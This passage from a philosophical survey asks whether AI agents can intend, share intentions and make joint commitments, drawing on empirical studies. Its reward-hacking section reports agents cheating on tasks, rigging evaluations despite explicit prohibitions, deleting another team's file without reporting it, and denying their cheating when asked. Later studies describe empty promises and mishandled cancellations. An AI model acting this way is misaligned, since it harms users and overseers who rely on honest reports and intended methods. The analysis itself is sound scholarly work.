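Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, are sceptical about a slightly different matter, whether AI systems can assert things. They require that the system's outputs have the function of describing the world, and that those who deal with the system be able to sanction it. They think that models without the later phase of training fail the first requirement. Models that developers have trained to be correct may meet it, but fail the second.

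Williams and Tim Bayne have proposed a middle category, "proto-assertion", for what chatbots do. A simpler reply is available for intentions, which do not require sanctions. A castaway can plan to build a raft even though nobody is there to sanction him. If the need for sanctions is a problem for AI agents, it will be when they make promises or take on obligations to others.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Others dispute the second premise. According to a summary on Iwan Williams's PhilPeople profile, he and five colleagues distinguish three kinds of intention that making art might require in *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, and point to evidence that all three may arise in at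 least some generative models.

### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a model carrying out a task, which is very different from writing a line of verse. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, so its lapses are a poor guide to what the strongest agents would do. The model moved one square at a time through a grid towards a goal, with the whole grid in view. The researchers used five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid.

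The model moved well on small, open grids and less well on large or crowded ones. On the smallest grids, 97.3 percent of its moves lay on a shortest route, compared with 78.7 percent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that its moves depended on the task rather than on incidental features of the layout.

In one variant, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. This is more recognisably means-end reasoning than choosing words for a couplet, since fetching the key makes sense only as a way to get through the door.

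The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards it. In another variant, one of two equally short paths had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3 percent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71.4 against 75.5 percent). Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games that keys mean progress.

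These variants test whether the goal rules out conflicting options. The two-path result is little evidence against an intention to reach the goal, because preferring one of two equally good routes is consistent with that intention. The detours in the grid without a door are stronger evidence. An intention to reach the goal by the shortest route should exclude a trip to collect something useless, yet the model sometimes made one. Still, it reached the goal in 98.9 percent of these runs, so the failure to exclude conflicting options was only partial.

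An agent can make a wrong move because it is no longer pursuing its goal or because it has misjudged where things are. To tell these apart, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The best probes identified only about 70 percent of squares correctly, and on average placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then checked the model's wrong moves against the reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9 percent of them would have been right if that grid had been the real one. Many of the model's wrong moves therefore look like sensible attempts to reach the goal, based on an inaccurate representation of the grid.

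They also tried to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. Their best probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5 percent of the time before the model had written out any reasoning, and 66.5 percent afterwards. But it was better at predicting all of the first five moves before the reasoning, succeeding 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. The accuracy of the reconstructed maps also fell after the reasoning, from about 75 to 60 percent.

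Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the focus of the model's activations from the wider layout to the next move. If so, the longer plan becomes harder to find inside the model just as the written reasoning becomes available to consult. This would fit the suggestion that an agent's plan is largely in its text, though the researchers didn't test that.

A probe can show that activations contain information without showing that the model uses it. When the researchers altered activations in a single layer, at the positions they had probed, the model's choice of move didn't change. It changed only when they altered all the layers at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or just before the model gave its move. The evidence from verse is stronger on this point, because a change at one token altered a whole line.

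### Keeping to the plan

Neither experiment is a demanding test of the last of the four jobs, resisting reconsideration. The model had to keep to its plan for only one line of the couplet, and the whole grid stayed in view at every move. Arghal and colleagues chose visible grids partly to rule out memory as a factor. They report that even leading models did poorly when they could see only part of a grid, and often doubled back for no reason.

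On a long task, the goal has to be stored somewhere between steps. Training gives the model lasting dispositions, but not the information that Mara wants a notice removed this morning. That information is in her request and in whatever the agent has written since. Friedman and Duede point out that in many products a model's context window, the text it can process at once, resets with each new conversation, and that operators can restrict it further. If the request drops out of the window and no note preserves it, the agent loses the goal even though nobody has found a reason to give it up.

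A model that forgets a plan may still have intended to carry it out, since people forget their intentions too. Keeping a note of a plan doesn't show that the model has an intention, either. Theo could write "notice down by nine" on a card and reconsider whether to do it each time he saw the card, in which case keeping the card wouldn't keep him committed to the plan. A written plan functions as an intention only if the model treats it as settled, continuing with it when nothing relevant has changed and revising it when something has.

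When an AI agent completes a long task, the plan in its text is the obvious candidate for what kept its steps on course. Failures are harder to interpret. Many of the user complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected concerned agents that departed from an approved plan. Such an agent may have lost the plan, misread it, or let something more attractive displace it, as happened with the useless key. Only the last is clearly a failure to resist reconsideration. To isolate it, researchers would have to keep the plan in the agent's text throughout and tempt the agent at different stages with options that gave it no good reason to change course.

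The deployed system's software can add some stability, for example by inserting the plan into the context at every step or blocking any command that would delete more than the notice. The system as a whole would then rule out options and keep to its goal better than the model does. But the block plays no part in working out how to remove the notice, and it would stay in place even if Mara had a good reason to want the whole site deleted. On the planning theory, a single state fills all four roles and yields to good reasons. The model with its written plan comes closer to this than either the model alone or the safeguards do.

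### Why the inside is not enough

Friedman and Duede would not accept even a complete account of a model's internals as enough to establish which mental states it has. They object to the common method of listing the features of a mental state and then searching a model for an internal state that has them, because different mental states can share most of the features on a list. A lawyer may take her client's innocence for granted in court without believing in it. To find out which attitude she has, one would have to see what she does when the setting, the stakes or the evidence changes. A probe that matches activations to the labels "true" and "false" can't distinguish taking a claim for granted from believing it.

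A case from neuroscience shows how observing behaviour can guide the search for mechanisms. Certain fish navigate using a weak electric field, which they adjust when another fish comes near so that the two fields don't interfere. Scientists first studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that such broad signals were mainly for communication, while prey produced narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

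The rhyming experiments give this objection some support. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the rhyme plan to two attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Setting only these two heads to their steered values reproduced between 59 and 93 percent of the effect in the four couplets they analysed. But the same heads did little when the model was answering questions. The apparent intention in a couplet may therefore be specific to couplets, and it would be rash to infer from it how an agent pursues a goal on a website.

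Behaviour alone is also incomplete evidence of intention. In 2024, Ward and colleagues formally defined intention and used the definition to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour. But Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent may fail because a task is too hard for it, whatever its goal, and that an agent with a quite different goal may behave well when doing so happens to serve that goal. Friedman and Duede want researchers to begin with behaviour without abandoning internal methods. They propose varying the conditions around the model, including its training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools and the context window.

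Mara could test the agent in Theo's place by varying the task. She could disable the usual editor and see whether the agent finds another acceptable way to remove the notice. She could offer it a command that removes the order form along with the notice. She could also send it an irrelevant message halfway through one run and, in another, a message that the owner now wants the notice to stay. An agent that found new means, declined the destructive command, ignored the irrelevant message and stopped for the relevant one would be behaving as Theo's intention leads him to behave, across a wider range of cases than any couplet can supply. If internal studies then found that the same plan was guiding it each time, the planning theory would give little reason to deny that it intended the notice to come down. Bratman would still ask whether it intended this to come about partly through Mara's intention.

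## Whether people and AI systems can know and adjust to each other's plans

Even if the AI agent in Theo's place intends the notice to come down, on Bratman's account it doesn't yet share an intention with Mara. Each of them must also intend that the notice come down partly through the other's intention. If AI agents have intentions, Mara can meet this condition easily, since she can't edit the site and is relying on the agent to keep pursuing the task. The agent would show that it meets the condition by stopping if she changed her mind, leaving her the decisions she means to make, and telling her when the page is ready to check. An agent that needed her approval and forged it would fail the condition, even if she would have approved, because its plan would no longer depend on her intention, just as the traveller's plan doesn't depend on his companion's intention when he throws him into the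 boot of a car.

### Prayer, rain and other minds

An agent can give Mara's intention a part in its plan only if it represents her as having that intention. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute mental states and use them to predict and explain behaviour. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (Tiehen, 2026, *Philosophy of AI*) argues that large language models don't have this ability. Tiehen claims that they can't have intentions about mental states, though he takes no stand on whether they have intentions at all. If he is right, an AI agent's intention can't interlock with Mara's.

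He starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between learning which events go together and learning what would happen if someone intervened. Church records from Murcia, Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, show that rain was 71 percent more likely on a given day if the church there had held prayers for it within the past month. Prayer may bring rain, or, as the economists who studied the records think, long dry spells may lead people to pray and also tend to end in rain. The correlation fits both explanations, so it doesn't show whether a prayer would make it rain tomorrow. Pearl concludes that a system can learn about causes only if it starts with some causal assumptions. Standard deep learning models start with none, so in his view they learn only which events tend to go together.

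Tiehen adds that theory of mind is a theory about causes. Nobody could understand its claims, such as that beliefs and desires combine to cause actions, without understanding causation. A language model without that understanding would therefore have no concept of an intention, and could not intend anything about Mara's intentions.

Tiehen assumes Pearl's view without defending it, and the assumption is doubtful for AI agents in particular. An agent runs a command and sees the result, and developers can train it on which of its actions succeeded. In Pearl's terms, that is closer to intervening than to observing. Tiehen could answer that a system without causal assumptions cannot recognise its own actions as interventions, but the dispute would then be about what models have learned, which is a matter of degree. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe models' ability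 to answer "What if?" questions as "relatively shallow" and leave open how far it can develop. A shallow grasp of causes would give a model a poor theory of mind, but Tiehen's argument requires that it have no theory of mind at all.

### What false-belief tests measure

Tiehen also has to explain why models do well on tests of theory of mind. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who predicts that Sally will look in the basket understands that Sally has a false belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the early dispute over such tests. Michal Kosinski tested models on forty stories written for his study, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman, however, found that small changes to such stories misled the older GPT-3.5.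 In one of his versions, a person finds a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model failed to predict that the person would know what was inside.

Those models are long out of date, but Ullman also made an argument that doesn't depend on how well a model scores. A correct answer is evidence of theory of mind in people because of how people reach it, and a model may reach it differently. Tiehen suggests that models rely on statistical relations between words like "belief" and "intention" without representing the mental states the words refer to.

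In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how models solve the task, mainly using the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found a group of attention heads in the model's middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. A second group, in later layers, retrieves the word for the answer. They also used stories about photographs that no longer match the scene and tasks without natural language, and concluded that the model relied on general-purpose mechanisms.

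This supports Tiehen's claim that passing the test is weak evidence of a theory of mind, since the model can pass without any machinery specific to minds. But the mechanism he proposes doesn't fit well either, because statistics about the word "belief" wouldn't help with a photograph. Keeping track of how Sally's picture of the room differs from the room is a large part of understanding that she is wrong, but it doesn't include understanding that her belief leads her to go to the basket when she wants the marble. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also performs computations specific to beliefs.

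Harder tests involve beliefs about beliefs. Tiehen cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 answered 93 percent of sixth-order questions correctly, against 82 percent for human adults. A sixth-order question has six layers of mental states, in the pattern "I know that you believe that I want..." *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) suggests that such scores can mislead, because simpler reasoning often yields the right answer. On questions certified to exclude such shortcuts, the average accuracy of four leading models fell from 73.5 percent at the first order to 20.0 percent at the fourth. The best of them, GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92.0 to 32.5 percent.

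Human participants did even worse on the fourth-order questions, answering 6.7 percent correctly, but they couldn't reread the stories. People who can't answer such questions still carry sofas together, so a low fourth-order score can't disqualify an AI agent from sharing an intention. Interlocking intentions require only that each party have an intention about the other's intention.

A better reason for caution is that these tests are short. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that models' scores still vary with the wording of the task. They add that an agent may give a plausible account of someone's intentions without keeping it consistent or revising it when new evidence arrives. If Mara mentions in passing that she wants to keep the order form, the agent has to take this into account an hour later.

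### Joint action with less

Children pose a similar problem for theories of shared intention. Psychologists hold that children act jointly with others before they have a robust theory of mind, yet Bratman's conditions seem to require one. Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, argues that a young child can share an intention by adopting one that a more competent partner communicates. The child acts on it without deliberating independently, while the partner manages the interaction. The intention must be that the two of them do something, such as build a tower.

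Adults do something similar. In one of Story's examples, a colleague phones and asks him to find a document in their shared office. She tells him to try the filing cabinet, then the bookshelf, then her desk, where he finds it. Story says they searched for it jointly, although she did the deliberating and he acted on her intentions.

An AI agent might be able to take up Mara's intention in this way without understanding much about intentions, but her message would have to communicate the right one. "Take down the notice" gives the agent a goal of its own, whereas "Let's get the notice down by nine, you edit and I'll check" gives it a goal that includes her. The roles also differ from those in Story's cases, where the partner who understands minds runs the interaction. Mara understands minds, but the agent chooses the steps, possibly while she is asleep. If she stayed at her screen and told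 it which page to open next, she would be like the colleague on the phone. Story's account helps less as the agent works out more of the task alone.

Another way to lower the requirements is to drop common knowledge. The philosopher Olle Blomberg has argued that accounts like Bratman's, which build shared intention out of individual intentions, should do this. A small change to Mara's story supports him. Suppose Theo answers her proposal with "Yes, let's", and Mara reads it, but his phone dies before he finds out whether she has. He removes the notice anyway, and she checks the page. Each knows what the other intends to do, but Theo doesn't know that Mara knows what he intends, so they lack common knowledge. It would still be strange to deny that they took the notice down together.

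### Plans, logs and approvals

An AI agent can show Mara its plan before it acts, keep a log of what it has done, or ask her to confirm a step. She can learn from the plan what the agent is going to do and from the log what it did, though often too late to object. The agent can't tell from either one whether she has read it. Two colleagues at a whiteboard are in a better position because each can see the plan and see the other looking at it.

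A confirmation request comes closer to the whiteboard because Mara has to reply, but her reply is good evidence of what she accepts only if she has read the request. Suppose the agent proposes to delete the notice from two pages, and she clicks "approve" without reading. She still thinks the agent will change only the front page, but the agent's text now falsely records that she accepts both deletions, which gives the agent less reason to check. They are therefore further from common knowledge than if the agent had never asked.

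Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated requests for approval burden people, and that a request achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to judge it. It would help to ask Mara a question she couldn't sensibly answer without reading it, such as whether to delete both copies of the notice or keep the one on the archive page.

A plan that both parties have read can also go out of date. Suppose that at eight o'clock the owner extends the deadline for orders, so the notice now needs a new date instead of being deleted. The plan on file hasn't changed, but it is no longer a good guide. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) of Microsoft Research argue that shared access to information doesn't guarantee a shared basis for action. They illustrate this with studies of two teams and their own experience with AI agents, but don't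 present these as a test of the claim. One scientific team, which they followed from March to June 2026, moved from using AI ad hoc to working with shared specifications and structured rounds of questions. These changes also helped the team's human members understand one another.

Lindley and colleagues cite earlier findings that suggest weaknesses on both sides. In a 2024 study of dialogue, language models made fewer of the small moves, such as acknowledging and clarifying, by which people establish that they understand each other, and seemed to presume common ground instead. People, in turn, give AI models infrequent, low-quality feedback. Mutual responsiveness requires both parties to adjust, so Mara can cause it to fail as easily as the agent can. If she sends her message and doesn't look again until nine, she won't have responded to anything the agent did, even if it responded to everything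 she said.

### Two agents, one program

The most detailed experiment on meshing plans paired AI agents with each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks in which two agents each had to add a different feature to the same software. The features were compatible, but in about three quarters of the tasks the researchers' own solutions changed the same code in conflicting ways. Each agent worked on a separate copy, knew only its own feature at the start, and could message the other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, they also had a single agent add both features.

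Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent working alone. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits but made no significant difference to success. When the first message contained a plan, the edits conflicted in 29.4 percent of runs, compared with 51.5 percent otherwise. Agents could evidently agree on who would change which lines. But in one case, two agents divided the lines correctly and still failed because they had never discussed what values their code should use. Their subplans didn't mesh in Bratman's sense, because carrying out both did not produce a working program.

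Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination had failed. They attributed 42 percent of the failures to wrong expectations, in which one agent clearly stated what it was doing and the other acted as if it weren't doing it. In one run, an agent announced it would use a function its partner was writing. The partner said where the function would go, but the first agent worked as if that code would not exist. Broken commitments accounted for another 32 percent. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported it had done so, but the merged program did not contain the check. The remaining 26 percent were communication failures, such as not answering a direct question.

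The wrong expectations matter most for shared intention. The agents had the written information they needed about each other's plans but didn't adjust to it. A visible plan would not help Mara much if the agent also didn't adjust to her replies.

Still, these results don't show that AI agents can't act jointly. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better. The researchers gave each agent the separate goal of getting its own feature into the merged program, so the pairs were in some ways more like strangers avoiding each other on a pavement than friends out for a walk. The agents also couldn't inspect each other's work, whereas Mara can open the page and look. Khatua and colleagues believe that cooperating with people draws on the same abilities, but they didn't test this.

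A few pairs did coordinate well without prompting. In some of these runs, one agent proposed alternative ways to divide the work, specifying what each agent would do, and the other chose one. This is close to what Bratman means when he says that a shared intention gives people a framework for bargaining. Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents can coordinate, but not reliably.

### Routes that the plan excludes

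An agent can also reach the user's goal, or appear to, by a route that the user's plan rules out. One form of this is reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

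| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But this uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between the top and the bottom of the table.

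In one scenario Faisal describes, the user asked an agent to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This freed up the space, but no sensible person making that request would have planned to do it that way, and without a report, the user wouldn't learn from the agent what it had done.

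These rates are most relevant to Bratman's belief condition. Someone who gave tasks like these to GPT-6.2 Astra could reasonably believe that the two of them would succeed in the way they intended, but someone using Gemini 3.8 Flash could not, because that agent would more often than not take a route the person hadn't intended. Ludwig would drop this condition, but even he requires the parties to intend that their subplans mesh, at least roughly.

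A low rate of cheating isn't evidence that an agent has that intention, since a timer that removes the notice at nine never cheats either. A single case of cheating also doesn't prove that the intention is missing. When Theo borrowed his colleague's password, the verdict depended on whether he had guessed that Mara would object. Similarly, an agent may have missed a limit that the user never stated, or it may have been given the limit and bypassed it.

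Stating the limit is one way to separate these cases. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention cheating. The second told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The third listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 percent under the first set to 8.5 percent under the third. Much of the cheating therefore resembles the case in which it never occurred to Theo that Mara might mind, and users can prevent it by giving fuller instructions.

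It is harder to excuse the other results, in which eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. The method also shifted from searching the web towards probing the systems that ran the test. *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* describes an experiment in which four models, including Claude Opus 4, acted as agents and faced a sorting task that they couldn't complete. The agents often rigged the evaluation even when the prompt prohibited it, and often acknowledged that their approach was dishonest. An agent that acknowledges this and carries on must have noticed the limit. Its plan doesn't mesh with the user's, and nothing suggests that it tried to make them mesh, as a partner would have done by telling the user that the task was impossible.

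Outside such tests, people complain more often about agents that do too much. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports. An AI classifier labelled 43.4 percent as overeagerness, 17.2 percent as destructive actions and 6.0 percent as reward hacking, with some reports counted under several labels. These shares of complaints don't measure how often agents misbehave, but they suggest that the limits agents cross in everyday work are often ones the user never thought to state.

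Mara can respond to a departure from the plan only if she finds out about it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit to cheating when asked. A Chinese account of the same test, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), puts the rates of attempted cheating between 7.8 and 14.1 percent and adds that, according to the institute, cheating doesn't imply a humanlike intent to deceive. Such intent makes little difference to common knowledge. If the agent tells Mara that it followed the plan when it didn't, she has a false belief about how the notice came down and can't object to what the agent did.

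## Whether an AI system can be jointly committed

Suppose Mara writes to the AI agent, "Let's get the notice down by nine. You edit and I'll check," and it replies, "Yes, let's." On Gilbert's account, the same reply from Theo would have created a joint commitment, whatever he privately intended. The agent's reply creates one only if the agent is the kind of thing that can take on such a commitment.

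The agent would have to be able to express readiness, and to understand that it then can't withdraw alone and owes Mara its part. It would also have to be in a position to demand that she do her part and to rebuke her if she doesn't.

### Saying yes

An AI agent can say it is ready to enter a joint commitment, but on Gilbert's account those words must express a readiness that the speaker really has. Promises raise a similar problem. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens asks whether someone who receives a promise by email has been promised anything, now that a language model may have written it.

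A speaker who is ready to do something can normally do it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that an agent's tools and software give it no way to keep, such as a chatbot's promise to remind the user tomorrow when it won't run again until the user writes. The researchers gave models 293 requests that invite such promises. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, four fairly small open models failed in 45.9 percent of their responses, either by making an empty promise or by falsely reporting that they had already done the task. GPT-6.1 Sol had a lower failure rate, 4.4 percent, mostly because it declined or asked a question instead. Telling the open models that they ran only when the user wrote cut their failures nearly in half.

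The same reply can therefore be empty in one deployment and not in another. Mara's agent can say it will look at the page again at nine, but it needs a scheduler to do so. People also promise things they can't do. Someone who agrees to help move a sofa on a day when he will be abroad has still agreed, and he owes an apology when he notices. An empty promise is evidence that the speaker misjudges their own abilities, but it doesn't prove that they can't make commitments.

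### Calling it off

In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models track who can end a commitment. They simulated an office chat in which a team member asks an AI assistant to do something later, such as booking a room once the agenda is final. The assistant promises to do it, in words the researchers wrote. Someone then cancels, and later the agenda becomes final. Only the person who made the request, or someone with authority from her or from the operator, can release the assistant from its promise. The table gives the results when the assistant had no instructions about who could cancel.

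| Model | Dropped the promise though nobody had cancelled | Kept going after the requester cancelled directly | Dropped it without asking her after a colleague or bot cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 69% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 39% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 39% | 61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

Qwen3.5-9B would acknowledge that the requester had cancelled and then book the room anyway a few turns later. The larger models would instead drop the promise when the requester had not cancelled. The last column includes hints and automated notices, which GPT-6.1 Sol usually checked with the requester. But it dropped the promise in 83 percent of runs when a colleague directly told it not to book the room, and in every run when the requester's manager did.

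A paragraph explaining who could cancel lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's figure in the last column to 1 percent, even with managers' cancellations now included. It did much less to stop the smallest Qwen model from carrying out promises it had been released from. The strongest models can evidently follow the rule when it is stated, but they don't reliably treat a promise as belonging to the person who received it, whereas Rom knew without a written policy that a stranger couldn't release Queenie from their shopping trip.

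The experiment tests promises, which the recipient can cancel alone. To test for the concurrence that Gilbert describes in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, researchers would have to give the assistant a reason to leave a joint activity early and see whether it asked its partner first.

### Owing and demanding

An agent might know who can release it from a commitment and still give the commitment no weight. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six economic games, including one in which a lake's fish population collapses if the group catches too many. Each model had a publicly announced move and then chose its actual move in private. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of scenarios.

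That rate is weak evidence about joint commitment. The researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models had not expressed readiness for anything. An agent can also have a commitment and break it, as Queenie shows when she slows down and apologises. The models' written reasoning is better evidence, and it mostly showed no awareness of breaking a promise. If an agent never considers a commitment, even to override it, it is hard to see how it could have understood that it owed anybody anything. Written reasoning is an incomplete record, though, and newer models may do better.

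An agent can also write, "You said you would check the page by nine." On Gilbert's account, the standing to rebuke comes from having helped to create the commitment. Whether the message is a rebuke or only looks like one therefore depends on whether the agent was a party to the commitment, not on any further skill.

Gilbert says that the obligations of joint commitment aren't moral ones, so a party needs no moral sense. But it must understand what it is entering into, so the difference between committing oneself and imitating commitment matters. A parrot trained to squawk "Yes, let's" isn't committed to anything. An AI agent is much harder to dismiss as an imitator if it asks before leaving, keeps to its part when something more attractive comes along, and presses its partner to do theirs.

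### Two firms that build creatures

Gilbert herself has imagined artificial parties to joint commitments. Bratman uses a method called "creature construction", in which he imagines designing simple creatures and adding capacities step by step. Gilbert replies with a story about two firms whose business is designing creatures. A customer called the Decider, or Dee, wants human-like creatures who will carry a heavy table up her steps, play string quartets and, in their free time, play together nicely.

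The Bratman firm offers creatures that have only individual intentions. Each creature's intention to act with another persists if and only if the other's does, but each still controls its own intention. Dee suspects that this will make them unstable, because a creature can drop its intention when something better comes along, perhaps halfway up the steps. The firm could add a moral sense but can't guarantee the results, since a creature might become a follower of Ayn Rand and leave whenever it liked.

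The Gilbert firm's creatures can make joint commitments. They know that a joint commitment should override contrary inclinations and that none of them can withdraw from it alone. Dee worries that they will constantly fear one another's rebukes. She places her order after the firm assures her that rebukes are optional and that a creature will help a struggling partner when that works better.

The objection identifies a real difference between the theories, but it overstates how much security Dee gets. People can still quit a joint commitment, even though quitting is a breach. Gilbert's own hikers, Ned and Olive, both secretly decide to turn back. Her creatures will be reliable only if they care about what they owe, and that depends on their psychology just as much as the steadiness of intentions does in Bratman's creatures. Gilbert's creatures do have partners who can call them back, which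 is useful on the steps but less useful for an AI agent that works while its user sleeps.

In the story, the Gilbert firm's creatures can commit themselves even though the firm built them and Dee decides what they commit themselves to, apart from their own amusements. So an AI agent isn't ruled out as a party just because a company built it and a user tells it what to do. Gilbert suggests that beings might make joint commitments because someone manufactured them to do so or because they evolved that way.

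But Gilbert stipulates that her creatures are human-like and understand joint commitment, whereas someone would have to show this about an AI system. The creatures also commit themselves to one another, not to Dee. She doesn't carry the table, and she can cancel the quartet without the players' agreement. The story is therefore a better match for two AI agents that Mara has set to work on the website than for Mara and one agent. To have a joint commitment with the agent, Mara would have to be both its owner and its partner.

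### Persons and authentic others

Some philosophers think no machine of the present kind could be a partner. In a talk summarised in the Collective Intentionality Conference's *Norms and commitments in human-robot cooperative interactions* (2020), Raul Hakli argued that robots lack the autonomy that personhood and moral agency require, so nobody can fittingly hold them responsible. He concluded that, strictly speaking, they can't be subjects of commitments or take part in joint actions. He allowed that engineers could make them behave exactly as participants do, and that people could then adopt a "social stance" towards them, treating them as partners because it is useful.

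Gilbert's account gives reason to doubt that joint commitment requires full responsibility. Six-year-olds are not yet fully responsible, but they can plan, agree to build a den, and complain when one of them wanders off. Hakli could answer that children are at least becoming responsible. Others reject his starting point. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that an AI system can be accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms, and that researchers could test for this.

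*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) objects on different grounds, arguing that normative standing is something people confer on one another by keeping track of what each has undertaken, rather than a capacity. On this view, an AI system's outputs enter the practice only as things for people to assess. If that is right, a more capable model would be no closer to having standing, though a change in human practice might give it some. On Gilbert's theory, by contrast, two strangers on an empty road can give each other standing by agreeing to walk together, without anyone else conferring it.

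Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, argue that sharing an intention requires mutual recognition between authentic "others". They describe a playwright and an actor who create a play together. The actor may not grasp all of the script, but she can rely on the playwright's understanding of what they are doing, and each knows that the other knows it. If the playwright replaces her with an AI tool that reads the lines aloud, he may get a good performance, but nobody understands the play with him. Following the philosopher Sebastian Rödl, they say that joint action needs "consciousness of consciousness", which no improvement in modelling other minds could supply.

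The example is an easier case for Zhang and Varshney than an AI agent would be, because a tool that reads lines aloud doesn't ask what a scene is for or suggest cutting it. But their main claim doesn't depend on the example. They think an AI system lacks consciousness, so even a perfect model of the playwright's mind would only simulate recognition. Brinck and Balkenius (2018), in *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, offer a less demanding account. They take recognition to be the acknowledgement of another as an individual, and look at how it shows in behaviour and how engineers might build it into robots. Gilbert requires that the parties' expressions of readiness be common knowledge. She would side with Zhang and Varshney only if common knowledge required consciousness, which would need a separate argument.

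### Entitlements without feelings

Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, defends the opposite view. He is concerned with the small entitlements people have when they do things together, such as a hiker's entitlement to hear that her companion is leaving, rather than with human rights or the right to vote. He asks us to imagine two people building a house or playing chess, one of whom has no conscious experience but behaves just as before. It seems odd to say that she can no longer demand that the other play by the rules. If a robot behaved in the same way, Löhr sees no reason to treat it differently.

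Löhr's explanation is that we criticise partners to tell them on what conditions we will go on cooperating, and praise them to encourage more than we could have demanded. Criticism and praise can serve the same purposes with robots he calls "cooperobs", which can assess criticism, respond to it and, above all, refuse. In one example, a household robot tells a family member, John, to stop pushing it. When he carries on, it declines to make his sandwiches until he apologises. Löhr thinks it makes sense to say that John wasn't entitled to push it.

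The argument assumes that we use such words correctly when they serve their usual function. Löhr says that he doesn't argue for this assumption and needs it only to be plausible. It is plausible for criticism that serves to correct a partner. But Gilbert thinks that a rebuke also calls someone to account for neglecting what they owed. A robot that adjusts its behaviour after a complaint has been corrected, but that doesn't settle whether it has answered for neglecting what it owed.

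The power to refuse also limits how far Löhr's conclusion applies to present AI agents. Many decline certain requests, and an agent can say that it won't continue until Mara tells it which page she means. If she ignores this condition for cooperating, she is being a poor partner, at least in his sense. But Löhr accepts that an owner may still switch a robot off, and an agent that can be switched off when its user loses patience is in a weak position to insist on its conditions.

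### A sense of commitment

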